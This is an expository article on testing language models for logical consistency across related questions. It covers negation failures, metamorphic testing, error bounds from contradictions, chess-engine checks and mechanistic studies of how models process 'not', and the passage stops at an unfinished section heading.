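# Logical consistency across related questions as a test of grounded reasoning

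## What the test asks and what counts as grounded reasoning

Consistency testing examines a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, by asking it questions whose answers bear on one another and comparing its replies. For example, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that the model Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

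Calanzone and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old model that Meta released in 2023, using a compressed copy that stores its numbers at reduced precision. The albatross result was not unusual for this model. Across a test set of everyday facts, it mostly gave a statement and its negation the same verdict, and gave them opposite verdicts in only 13% of pairs. Flipping a coin for each answer would produce opposite verdicts half the time, so random guessing cannot explain the score.

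### How one model can give both answers

A person who has just called an albatross an organism will remember doing so, but a language model asked the second question in a fresh conversation has no memory of its first answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, without any trace of earlier prompts. The model uses the question to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then replies with a likely one. The two albatross answers would be sure to be consistent if the probability of "true" after one question always equalled one minus the probability of "true" after the other. Nothing guarantees this, because the model calculates the two probabilities separately, from different strings of words.

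Training could in principle supply the missing link, but ordinary training does not aim at it. In supervised training, developers collect a data set $D$ of examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which adds up, over all the examples, the log-probability that the model gives to the desired output. Reinforcement learning puts a reward in place of the desired output, again one reward per response. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw attention to what both methods have in common: every term in the sum concerns a single input. No term gets worse because the answer to one question contradicts the answer to another. The albatross contradiction costs the model only as much as its one wrong answer does, and it costs nothing at all unless the negated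 question happens to be in the data.

Consistency can still arise this way. A model that answered everything correctly would also be consistent, since truths do not contradict one another. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge from a large enough model and varied enough data, but they doubt that more data of the usual kind will achieve it, because developers have already used most of the text that is easy to get. They propose training on the relations between answers instead.

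### The terms of the test

Questions are related when their true answers constrain one another. The simplest example is a question and its negation. A consistency check is a rule for how the answers must be related when the questions are related in a given way. For example, a question and its negation must receive opposite answers. A violation is a set of answers that breaks the rule.

A violation can require more than two answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Any two of these answers could be true together, but not all three, at least if "a bird has wings" means that every bird does.

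Invariance is giving the same answer when the wording or setting changes but the question does not. A model lacks invariance if it changes its verdict on a historical date because the user mentioned a different date, or because the user typed "begin" instead of "start". In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) remark that existing work concentrated on simple paraphrases. Yet a model can pass every paraphrase test and still be logically inconsistent, for example by answering "true" to every wording of a claim and to every wording of its negation.

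Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key, and each answer can be scored separately. A consistency check compares several answers and requires knowing only how the questions are related, so researchers can use it even when nobody knows the right answer.

The two measures can differ greatly. Calanzone and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama 2 on facts and on implications between facts, but not on negation. On factual questions, it then scored an F1 of 0.98 out of 1 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that suits lists in which most statements are false). But it gave opposite verdicts to a statement and its negation, as consistency requires, in only 1% of pairs.

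### What the test does not measure

"Consistent" can also mean giving the same answer each time to the same prompt. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the replies into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested took the same position in all 20 replies on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The questions were short and clear, and had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, because a model's replies can vary even when it isn't confused. It may interpret an ambiguous question differently each time, or it may have to choose between two options when it has no preference.

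A model can be steady in this way and still contradict itself about the albatross, by answering "true" to both questions 20 times out of 20.

Engineers also use repeated sampling to get better answers. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is chosen. This technique is called "self-consistency", a misleading name because it does not make the answers to different questions agree. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models short case files on topics such as scheduling or access rights, each with a set of about five linked questions. They then used a logic solver to check whether all the answers in a set could be true of the same case. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, answered directly, it got 80% of the questions right, and its answers were consistent in 56% of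 the sets. With 20 samples per question and a vote, those figures rose to 86% and 63%. Voting corrected some wrong answers, but each vote covers only one question, and more than a third of the sets were still inconsistent. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because a lighter run in the same paper puts the model's accuracy without voting at 68%. The solver also relied on translations of the answers into logic, and annotators who checked a sample found about 93% of them correct.

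Calibration is a separate property that measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its record. When a calibrated model claims 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Measuring this requires an answer key. A model that puts 99% on a falsehood and 1% on its negation is consistent but very badly calibrated. A model can also be well calibrated but inconsistent, because calibration is averaged over many questions and particular pairs of answers can still conflict.

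People who build language software often use "grounding" to mean connecting a model to a database or document collection from which it draws answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this epistemic grounding. Their classic example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that searched a store of rules and facts for possible diagnoses. A model that cites documents can still contradict itself, because its search may return one page for a question and a different page, making the opposite claim, for the question's negation.

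### Grounded reasoning and pattern completion

For consistency tests, grounded reasoning means answering by a process that depends on the fact in question and its logical relations. The answers change when the fact or its relations change, but not when only the wording does. Pattern completion means giving an answer because it usually follows similar wording, whether or not it fits the facts and logic of the case.

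The two albatross answers are what one would expect from pattern completion. "Albatross" and "organism" appear in the same kind of text, and the answer to a short question joining two such words is usually yes. A system that relies on this regularity gets the plain question right but the negated one wrong, because adding "not" reverses the correct answer while barely changing the wording. This would account for Llama 2's answers, though Calanzone and colleagues did not test that explanation. A tester can use the negated question to distinguish grounded reasoning from pattern completion, because the two lead to different answers there. They lead to the same answer on the plain question, so repeating that question would not distinguish them.

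Herrmann and Levinstein consider it a mistake to conclude that a language model must be completing patterns because its basic training rewards only predicting the next word. A system's goal does not settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text. Whether a particular model does this has to be tested, and the answer could well differ by topic. For example, a model might track the truth about simple arithmetic but only complete patterns about seabirds.

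### Three meanings of "grounded"

The word "grounded" covers three properties that are easy to run together.

A system may draw all its answers about a fact from one stored representation. Pres and colleagues describe a latent "world state" inside the model. If new information changes that state, every answer that depends on it should change too. Herrmann and Levinstein look for something similar, an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

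A system may apply valid inference, such as going from "A is larger than B" to "B is smaller than A", whatever A and B are. This fits what Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding, the idea that a word gets part of its meaning from its links with other words, including the inferences it allows.

Or the representation may be tied to the world, as the word "Paris" is to the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this referential grounding. The worry that computers lack it goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains each unknown symbol with more unknown symbols. Whether language models can achieve referential grounding is still disputed. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some can, including some that have learned from text alone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*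 (2025) argues that they get around Harnad's problem without solving it, and add nothing to whatever grounding human language already has. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if models refer to things at all, they do so through the relations among words that human use has left in language.

A program can answer related questions consistently even if the objects it describes don't exist. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, answered typed questions about a simulated scene of blocks, cones and balls. It kept a single record of where everything was, and it had rules for inferring new facts from old ones and an axiom that no two blocks can be in the same place. A program like this will give opposite answers when someone asks whether the red block is on the table and whether it is not, as consistency requires.

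Suppose a programmer gives the program two copies of the record, one out of date, and lets the wording of the question decide which copy the program consults. Every inference is still valid, but the answers contradict each other. Or suppose the programmer goes back to one record, connects it to a camera above a real table, and deletes the inference rules. The record now tracks real blocks, but if it contains "the block is left of the ball", the program can't answer whether the ball is right of the block.

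Grounded reasoning requires a representation that stays the same from question to question and inference that follows its logic. When the questions are about real things, such as albatrosses, it also requires a connection between the representation and those things. Consistency tests mainly assess the representation and the inference, because both affect whether answers agree with each other. A system without a connection to the world, such as SHRDLU, can still give answers that are all consistent.

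Whether inconsistency is evidence against grounding is a separate question from whether consistency is evidence for it. A contradiction may mean that no single representation produces the answers, but it may also come from a system that represents the fact correctly and mishandles the word "not". As for consistency, Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of their four requirements for anything belief-like in a model, but hold that it is too weak to identify a belief on its own because too many other structures satisfy it.

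## What a contradiction proves when the right answer is unknown

If a model says that an albatross is an organism and also that it is not, anyone can tell that it has made a mistake, even without knowing anything about birds. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this observation to propose a testing method for systems whose answers people cannot grade, either because the system is better at the task than any examiner or because nobody knows the answer yet.

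### The rule

Let $f$ be the system under test and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a group of questions. Their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ exist, but the tester doesn't know them. A consistency check consists of two conditions: $P$, which concerns the questions and which a person can verify, and $Q$, which concerns the answers. They must fit together so that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

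That is, whenever $P$ holds for the questions, $Q$ holds for their true answers. For negation, $P$ is "$x_2$ is the negation of $x_1$" and $Q$ is "$y_1$ and $y_2$ are opposite". The tester picks questions for which $P$ holds, asks the system, and checks whether $Q$ holds for its answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$.

Suppose $Q$ does not hold for the system's answers. If all those answers were true, they would be the same as $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $Q$ would hold for them. So at least one answer is wrong, though we can't tell which one from this argument.

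The argument holds only if each question has a true answer that stays the same whatever the system replies. Fluri and colleagues warn that this condition fails when a prediction influences the event it is about, as when people drop a plan because a model predicted it would go badly.

The same argument applies to larger groups of answers, like the three about magpies. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests how well models judge the extent to which flaws in a clinical trial may have biased its results. The model rates the risk of bias in five areas and gives an overall rating, which by rule must be as bad as the worst of the five. If a model rates one area "high risk" and the trial overall "low risk", at least one of its ratings is wrong, even if no expert has assessed that trial.

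### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Many programs have no practical test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on inputs derived from the first one and comparing the outputs.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points, $x$ and $y$, in a network. In a large network, checking that no shorter route exists is about as hard as finding the route. But if every link can be travelled in both directions, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. For any stop on the route, the shortest distances from $x$ to the stop and from the stop to $y$ must also add up to the total. Chen and colleagues wrote a version of the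 program with a deliberate mistake in how it updates distances, and showed that comparing its answers in these ways could expose the mistake.

A program can pass such tests and still be wrong, for example by overestimating the distance by the same amount in both directions.

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing. In machine learning, engineers had mostly used this technique where correct answers were hard to obtain. Fluri and colleagues wanted to extend it to cases where people could not produce correct answers at all.

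### How many errors there must be

Contradictions also put limits on how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes/no answers to 500 pairs of questions, each pair consisting of a question and its negation. In 60 pairs it gives the same answer to both. Exactly one of those two answers is wrong, so these pairs contain 60 errors. In the other 440 pairs the answers are opposite, as they should be, which means that both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong in $k$ of these pairs, the total number of errors is

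$$60 + 2k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 440.$$

The model has therefore made between 60 and 940 errors, so its error rate is between 6% and 94%. For $c$ contradictory pairs out of $n$, the error rate is between $c/(2n)$ and $1 - c/(2n)$.

The contradictions alone can't distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. If someone reversed all 1,000 answers, every right answer would become wrong and vice versa, but the same 60 pairs would be contradictory. The upper limit would be absurd for a model that does well on similar questions, but that judgment rests on evidence other than the contradictions.

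A contradiction proves an error, but a model that never contradicts itself could still have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The more a model contradicts itself, the more precisely a tester can work out its accuracy. Llama 2 70B, the model in the albatross example, gave opposite verdicts in only 13% of pairs. If it contradicted itself by giving the same verdict twice in all the others, it must have been wrong on between 43.5% and 56.5% of the answers, about as often as someone guessing.

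The same reasoning works when the answers come from different models. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies it to language models that grade the work of other models. If two judges disagree on 30 out of 100 yes/no questions, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge has made 15 or more. The paper proposes an alarm based on this. The user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program checks every possible split of the right answers, such as 60 yes and 40 no. If no split would allow all the judges to meet the standard, at least one of them falls short.

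The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that the test itself may be at fault, since some questions have no right answer. An official answer key may also be wrong, so it can be included in the calculation as another judge.

### The version for probabilities

A forecaster who gives probabilities can be inconsistent by degrees. Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its negation probability $q$, and the two add up to $1 + d$ instead of 1. Any coherent pair has the form $r$ and $1 - r$. Whatever $r$ is,

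$$|p - r| + |q - (1 - r)| \;\ge\; |p + q - 1| = |d|.$$

The two distances add up to at least $|d|$, so at least one is $|d|/2$ or more. If a model gives 70% to an event happening and 50% to it not happening, $d$ is 0.2. For any coherent pair of probabilities, at least one of the model's forecasts is then off by 10 percentage points or more. Fluri and colleagues used $|d|$ to score forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

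Similarly, if two numbers that should be equal differ by $D$, at least one of them is $D/2$ or more from the true value.

### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if every violation reveals a real error, and complete if it catches every error. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, so they mainly used rules that hold without exception and accepted that these would miss many errors.

A check is unsound when the questions are not related in the way the tester believes. This often happens with paraphrases. One question in the forecasting experiments was whether armed conflict between the United States and China would lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. GPT-4's paraphrase replaced the deaths with "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties can include the wounded, so a forecaster could reasonably give the paraphrase a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues filtered the paraphrases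 by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones.

When software writes the test questions and nobody reviews them, contradictions that don't reflect a real error by the model can be very common. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 rules such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". The models violated the rules in 18% of the tests. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real errors by the model.

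Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers. It treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, though both are correct.

Repeating a test doesn't reliably remove false alarms, because a badly rewritten question has the same flaw on every run. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, 46% of the false alarms due to faulty rewriting appeared every time, compared with 21% of the real errors.

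In the same experiment, the checks caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. Cho and colleagues could measure this because they had answer keys for the original questions. In about 27% of tests, the model passed even though its original answer was wrong, and in about 10%, it failed and its original answer was wrong. They suggest that a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the altered one wrong in a similar way.

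Even a real violation does little to help engineers fix the model. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads them to a particular piece of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that in a language model the cause may be spread over billions of parameters.

### Chess engines

Chess is a good domain for sound consistency checks. The best programs play far better than any human, so people can't grade their evaluations of individual positions. But even a beginner knows that certain pairs of positions must have the same value.

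Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score. This holds only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no right to castle, which depends on where the king and rook started. Fluri and colleagues therefore generated artificial positions without either.
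- Swapping the two sides' pieces, so that White has Black's position and the other way round, should not change the score for the player to move.
- When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects.
- Making the move that Leela itself recommends should not change them much either. Small changes are legitimate here, because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on, and Fluri and colleagues did not count them as failures.

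The last three used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions in which two scores that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
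| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but some of its failures were severe. The 0.09% in the top row is about 180 positions, and in each, at least one score was off by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

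The rates for different checks are hard to compare. The rotated boards were artificial, and each position had seven transformed versions, which gave Leela more chances to fail because only the largest difference counted.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. In the main tests, Leela examined 400 positions before giving a score. Increasing this eightfold, to 3,200, reduced violations in the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. With no search beyond the starting position, 11.2% of scores changed by more than 0.25.

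Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a program that kept the positions on which Leela was most inconsistent, combined and altered them, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. For a stronger setting of Leela, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the program found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. The program found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did, so it was better only at finding the larger failures. A low violation rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do when someone is trying to make it fail.

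### When a violation is not a bug

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied similar checks to Stockfish, another engine stronger than any human, and also found many violations. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated that study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and interpreted the violations differently.

Martin and colleagues first reproduced the original results. But those tests let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead and included many random positions. Four strong players they interviewed, two of them grandmasters, considered ten half-moves too few for any purpose. When they switched to positions from real games and let Stockfish look 20 half-moves ahead, most of the large violations disappeared. Both changes mattered, and more depth alone did not help on the original positions, where the check that swaps the two sides produced more violations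 than before.

Martin and colleagues traced the cause in Stockfish's code. The engine can't examine every continuation, so it uses what it has already found to decide which ones to skip. The order in which it considers moves therefore affects the score, and reflecting the board changes that order. To test this, they altered Stockfish to consider moves in matching order on both boards. At a search depth of ten half-moves, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds on real ones. At 20 half-moves, it completely removed only 10% on random positions and 5% on real ones, although about half then fell below 0.4 of a pawn. Many of the largest remaining differences were in positions where one side was already winning easily.

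They call the behavior "a feature, not a bug". Using the same order on both boards would slow the engine down without improving its play.

The argument from $P$ and $Q$ still holds. When Stockfish gives different scores to equivalent positions, at least one score is inaccurate. But this doesn't prove that the programmers made a mistake, because they may have accepted some inaccuracy to make the search faster. This explanation may not apply to Leela, which searches differently and which Martin and colleagues did not test.

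### Legal decisions

People who know all the facts of a case can still disagree about the right legal decision, so they may be unable to agree on an answer key. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model since replaced by newer ones, whether defendants should get bail. They took 1,560 real defendants from data that the news organization ProPublica had collected in Florida and made ten altered versions of each, changing only the criminal record, which was worse in five versions and better in the other five. They checked whether a worse record ever led to a more favorable decision, which it never should.

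GPT-3.5 violated the rule for 78 defendants, or 5%. That count includes moves between a decision and "undecided". The model switched between granting and refusing bail in the wrong direction for only 10 defendants. With a setting that makes its replies more random, violations fell to 21, including 2 such switches.

This check is sound only if a longer record can't be a reason for release, a judgment about justice that few people would dispute. Fluri and colleagues preferred this check to asking whether the defendant would reoffend, because beyond some number of crimes, one more could conceivably make reoffending less likely.

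The low violation rate is weak evidence that the decisions were good. The model saw only a few facts about each defendant, which made it easy to follow a simple rule. A simple rule, such as refusing bail to everyone, can be unjust and still produce no violations.

The other legal experiment used a smaller language model, trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case. It was right about 82% of the time. Fluri and colleagues took 500 cases, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase one fact in each test, and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction changed only in cases where the model's original estimate was close to 50%. They then paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, which they identified from its internal calculations. This changed the prediction in half of the cases where the model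 had predicted no violation, but in only 7% of those where it had predicted one.

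## Negation: asking whether something is not so

The albatross test adds "not" to a statement and checks whether the model's answer reverses. Some other ways of making a question negative don't reverse the correct answer.

### What a correct answer requires

A model's verdict has to reverse only if the "not" denies the whole sentence. The negation of "All birds can fly" is "Not all birds can fly". "No birds can fly" is a stronger claim, and a model should reject both it and the original. *Thunder-NUBench* (2026) tests this skill by presenting the negation of a sentence alongside similar sentences, such as ones that negate only part of it.

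A question can be negated with a word like "incorrect", which reverses the answer without changing the statement being asked about. The answer to "Is it correct that an albatross is an organism?" is yes, so the answer to "Is it incorrect that an albatross is an organism?" is no.

Two negations often cancel out, so a model that accepts "An albatross is an organism" should also accept "It is not incorrect that an albatross is an organism". But Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language models are not naysayers* that "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive".

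"What is not the capital of Spain?" has many right answers, including Paris and Lisbon. To be consistent, the model only has to avoid repeating its answer to "What is the capital of Spain?", since the same city can't both be and not be the capital. A sensible answer also names the right kind of thing, in this case another city.

### Early models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT is not*, tested it on pairs such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", comparing the probabilities it gave to "bird" and "tree". Adding "not" should have reversed which word was more probable, but it did not. In the same year, Kassner and Schütze argued that ordinary training on text does not teach negation well enough.

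Ettinger took the robin sentences from a 1983 experiment on people. Their early brain response to unexpected words was weaker for "bird" than for an unrelated word, even after "A robin is not a", where "bird" makes the sentence false. So people also have an automatic preference for the familiar pair, although they can then judge the sentence false.

Larger models did no better at first. Truong and colleagues gave open models of up to about 6 billion parameters sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of ..." and measured how often their top guesses were things that an expectorant is, such as medicine. The error rate was low but increased with model size. It also rose sharply when the same sentence without the negation came first, because the models tended to repeat what they had just read. The models performed at about chance when asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. On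 tests of inference with negation, only models with extra training to follow instructions did better than chance.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Recent models still fail on questions of this kind. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover facts, two cover reasoning about invented worlds, and two cover questions about images. A program negated the plain questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and making only small grammatical adjustments.

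A wrong answer to a negated question may mean only that the model doesn't know the underlying fact, a problem that Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) raise in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. Yoon and colleagues avoided it by counting only cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly. The table shows how often each model then gave the same answer to the negated question.

| Model | Plain questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
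|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

The results are averages over the benchmarks, and Llama and OLMo were tested only on the four without images. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did worst on SynthWorlds, a set of reasoning questions about fictional people and places, where they repeated their answers 68% and 65% of the time.

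When models did change their answers, the new answer was the same kind of thing as the old one in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. For example, a person replaced a person, or a color replaced a color.

The more probability a model gave to its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. Models also favored certain answers to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will do well on Spain and badly on France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues compared, models repeated their original answer more often when it was a favored one.

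### How "not" changes the answer

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one word to another, and units called neurons adjust the result. The model computes its answer at the last position in the prompt, so the effect of "not" has to reach that position.

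The word "not" affects the model's answer indirectly. In early layers, it mainly affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, these and other words pass the effect on to the last position. Subtracting the model's internal state there for the plain question from its state for the negated one gives a difference that points in a similar direction across topics such as capitals, colors and fathers-in-law (the average cosine similarity to the mean direction is 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper calls this shared direction the negation signal. It seems to mark the question as negated without picking out an alternative answer.

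Later layers produce the alternative. Some attention heads that would normally help retrieve "Madrid" draw less information from the word "Spain", which weakens the original answer. Other heads draw more from "the capital of", which promotes cities in general. Certain neurons then promote particular cities, such as Paris, usually the same ones whatever the original answer was.

So the model lowers Madrid's score and raises the score of a favored answer, rather than first identifying Madrid as the answer and then excluding it. This works if Madrid's score falls far enough and the favored answer isn't Madrid.

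To test this account, Yoon and colleagues took questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer and tried to undo the change. Subtracting the negation signal from Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the plain question did so in 56%. Resetting randomly chosen components had little effect on the model's preference between the two answers.

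The evidence is weaker for other model families. Removing the signal at one layer restored the original answer in 12% of cases for Qwen3.5 9B, compared with 1% when the signal was left in, and made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing it at an earlier layer had a larger effect on Llama.

When the model fails, the same process occurs but is too weak. In the cases Gemma 3 12B handled correctly, the share of one attention head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% in the plain question to 9% in the negated one. When the model repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Artificially strengthening the heads' and neurons' effects made the model change its answer in 42% of the cases it had got wrong.

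This fits the finding that confident answers are harder to change, but it doesn't fully explain it. If confident answers persist because the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval paths should support them more in the failures. Yoon and colleagues looked for this extra support and did not find it in any of the four models.

### A training remedy

The proposed remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, exaggerates the change that the model already makes. Let $s(x)$ be the model's scores for every possible first token of the answer to a plain question $x$, and $s(x^{\text{neg}})$ its scores for the negated version. The training target is

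$$s(x) + \beta\,[\,s(x^{\text{neg}}) - s(x)\,], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is what the model already does. The method increases $\beta$, up to a cap, until some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead. Suppose the plain question gives Madrid a score of 10 and Paris 4, and the negated question gives them 8 and 6. The "not" has moved both scores in the right direction, but Madrid still wins. With $\beta = 3$, Madrid falls to 4 and Paris rises to 10, which reverses the original lead of 6. A more confident answer needs a larger correction because it starts with a larger lead. The training also penalizes changes to the model's answers to plain questions.

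Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of the two factual benchmarks. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from that benchmark, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. The answers were still of the right kind, and scores on general tests barely changed.

Standard training methods raised the change rate just as much, but two that penalized the original answer often led the model to reply with something of the wrong kind. Training on examples of acceptable alternatives taught the model to give the same alternative almost every time. Within a category, such as sports, its most common answer made up 92% of its replies on the training benchmark. That model would pass almost every such check while ignoring which answer it had to avoid. When its most common answer was the original answer, it did worse than before training,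 changing its answer in only 19% of cases instead of 34%. The new method raised the rate from 34% to 40% for these cases and from 53% to 67% for the rest, though these numbers are hard to reconcile with its much higher overall rates.

### A competing explanation

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues give a different account of the failures. They tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a ..." and "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", and checked which of two candidate words each model ranked higher. The models ranked the right word higher 92% to 97% of the time on the plain prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the time on the negated ones.

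The model was not guessing, although the result looks that way. In at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, but not always far enough to change which word ranked first. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in later layers that promote words commonly found with the negated term, such as "bird" with "fly". When they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

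They also found that the models both suppress the wrong answer and promote alternatives to it. For "not a gas", middle layers promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". In Llama 3.1 8B, words related to the negated phrase were among the most strongly promoted in over 80% of examples, while signs of suppression appeared in just over 30%.

The two studies agree that models register the "not" but that something outweighs it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a separate shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the correction itself, which can be too weak or favor the wrong answer. Both could be right, since they used different questions. "Not a gas" suggests a definite group, solids and liquids, whereas "not the capital of Spain" covers nearly everything, so a model has a less definite group to represent.

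Either way, the failures differ somewhat from what the definition of pattern completion suggests. The models respond to the change in meaning, but they often still answer with the familiar association.

### Could the model be correcting a slip?

Someone who receives the message "What is not the capital of Spain?" might reasonably take the "not" for a typo and answer "Madrid", because people hardly ever need to ask that question. If models are making the same guess, giving the same answer with and without the "not" is not a failure to understand negation, and the check is unsound.

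The paper's validation doesn't rule this out. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna review 126,756 candidate questions for grammar, clarity and whether the negation covered the whole question. It rejected 17% of them, mostly questions with "never", which can add a meaning about time. But it was told to judge grammaticality, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", and not to reject a question for being unusual. Three of the researchers applied the same criteria to 240 questions, and all three found the meaning unambiguous in 99% of them. These checks show that the questions have a clear literal meaning, but not that an ordinary reader would take them literally. The study has no human baseline for how often people answer "Madrid", and its comparison with humans relies on earlier research into how people understand negated sentences.

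The link with confidence fits the charitable reading, because the more familiar the plain question is, the more its negated version looks like a mistake. The effect of favorite answers fits less well, because a model that ignored the "not" as a slip would answer "Madrid" regardless of which city it tends to name under negation. The partial suppression inside the model also looks more like an incomplete correction than a choice to ignore the word, though both may be involved.

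A direct test would be to tell the model to take the question literally and see whether the repetition stops. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-based variant labelled "incorrect option", which might have served as this test, but left it out of the benchmark. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, found that prompts warning about negation or giving the model a suitable persona raised overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, although the gain on one type of negation reached 25 points. Their tasks were different, so this is only indirect evidence that reminders help little.

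### Questions that invite agreement

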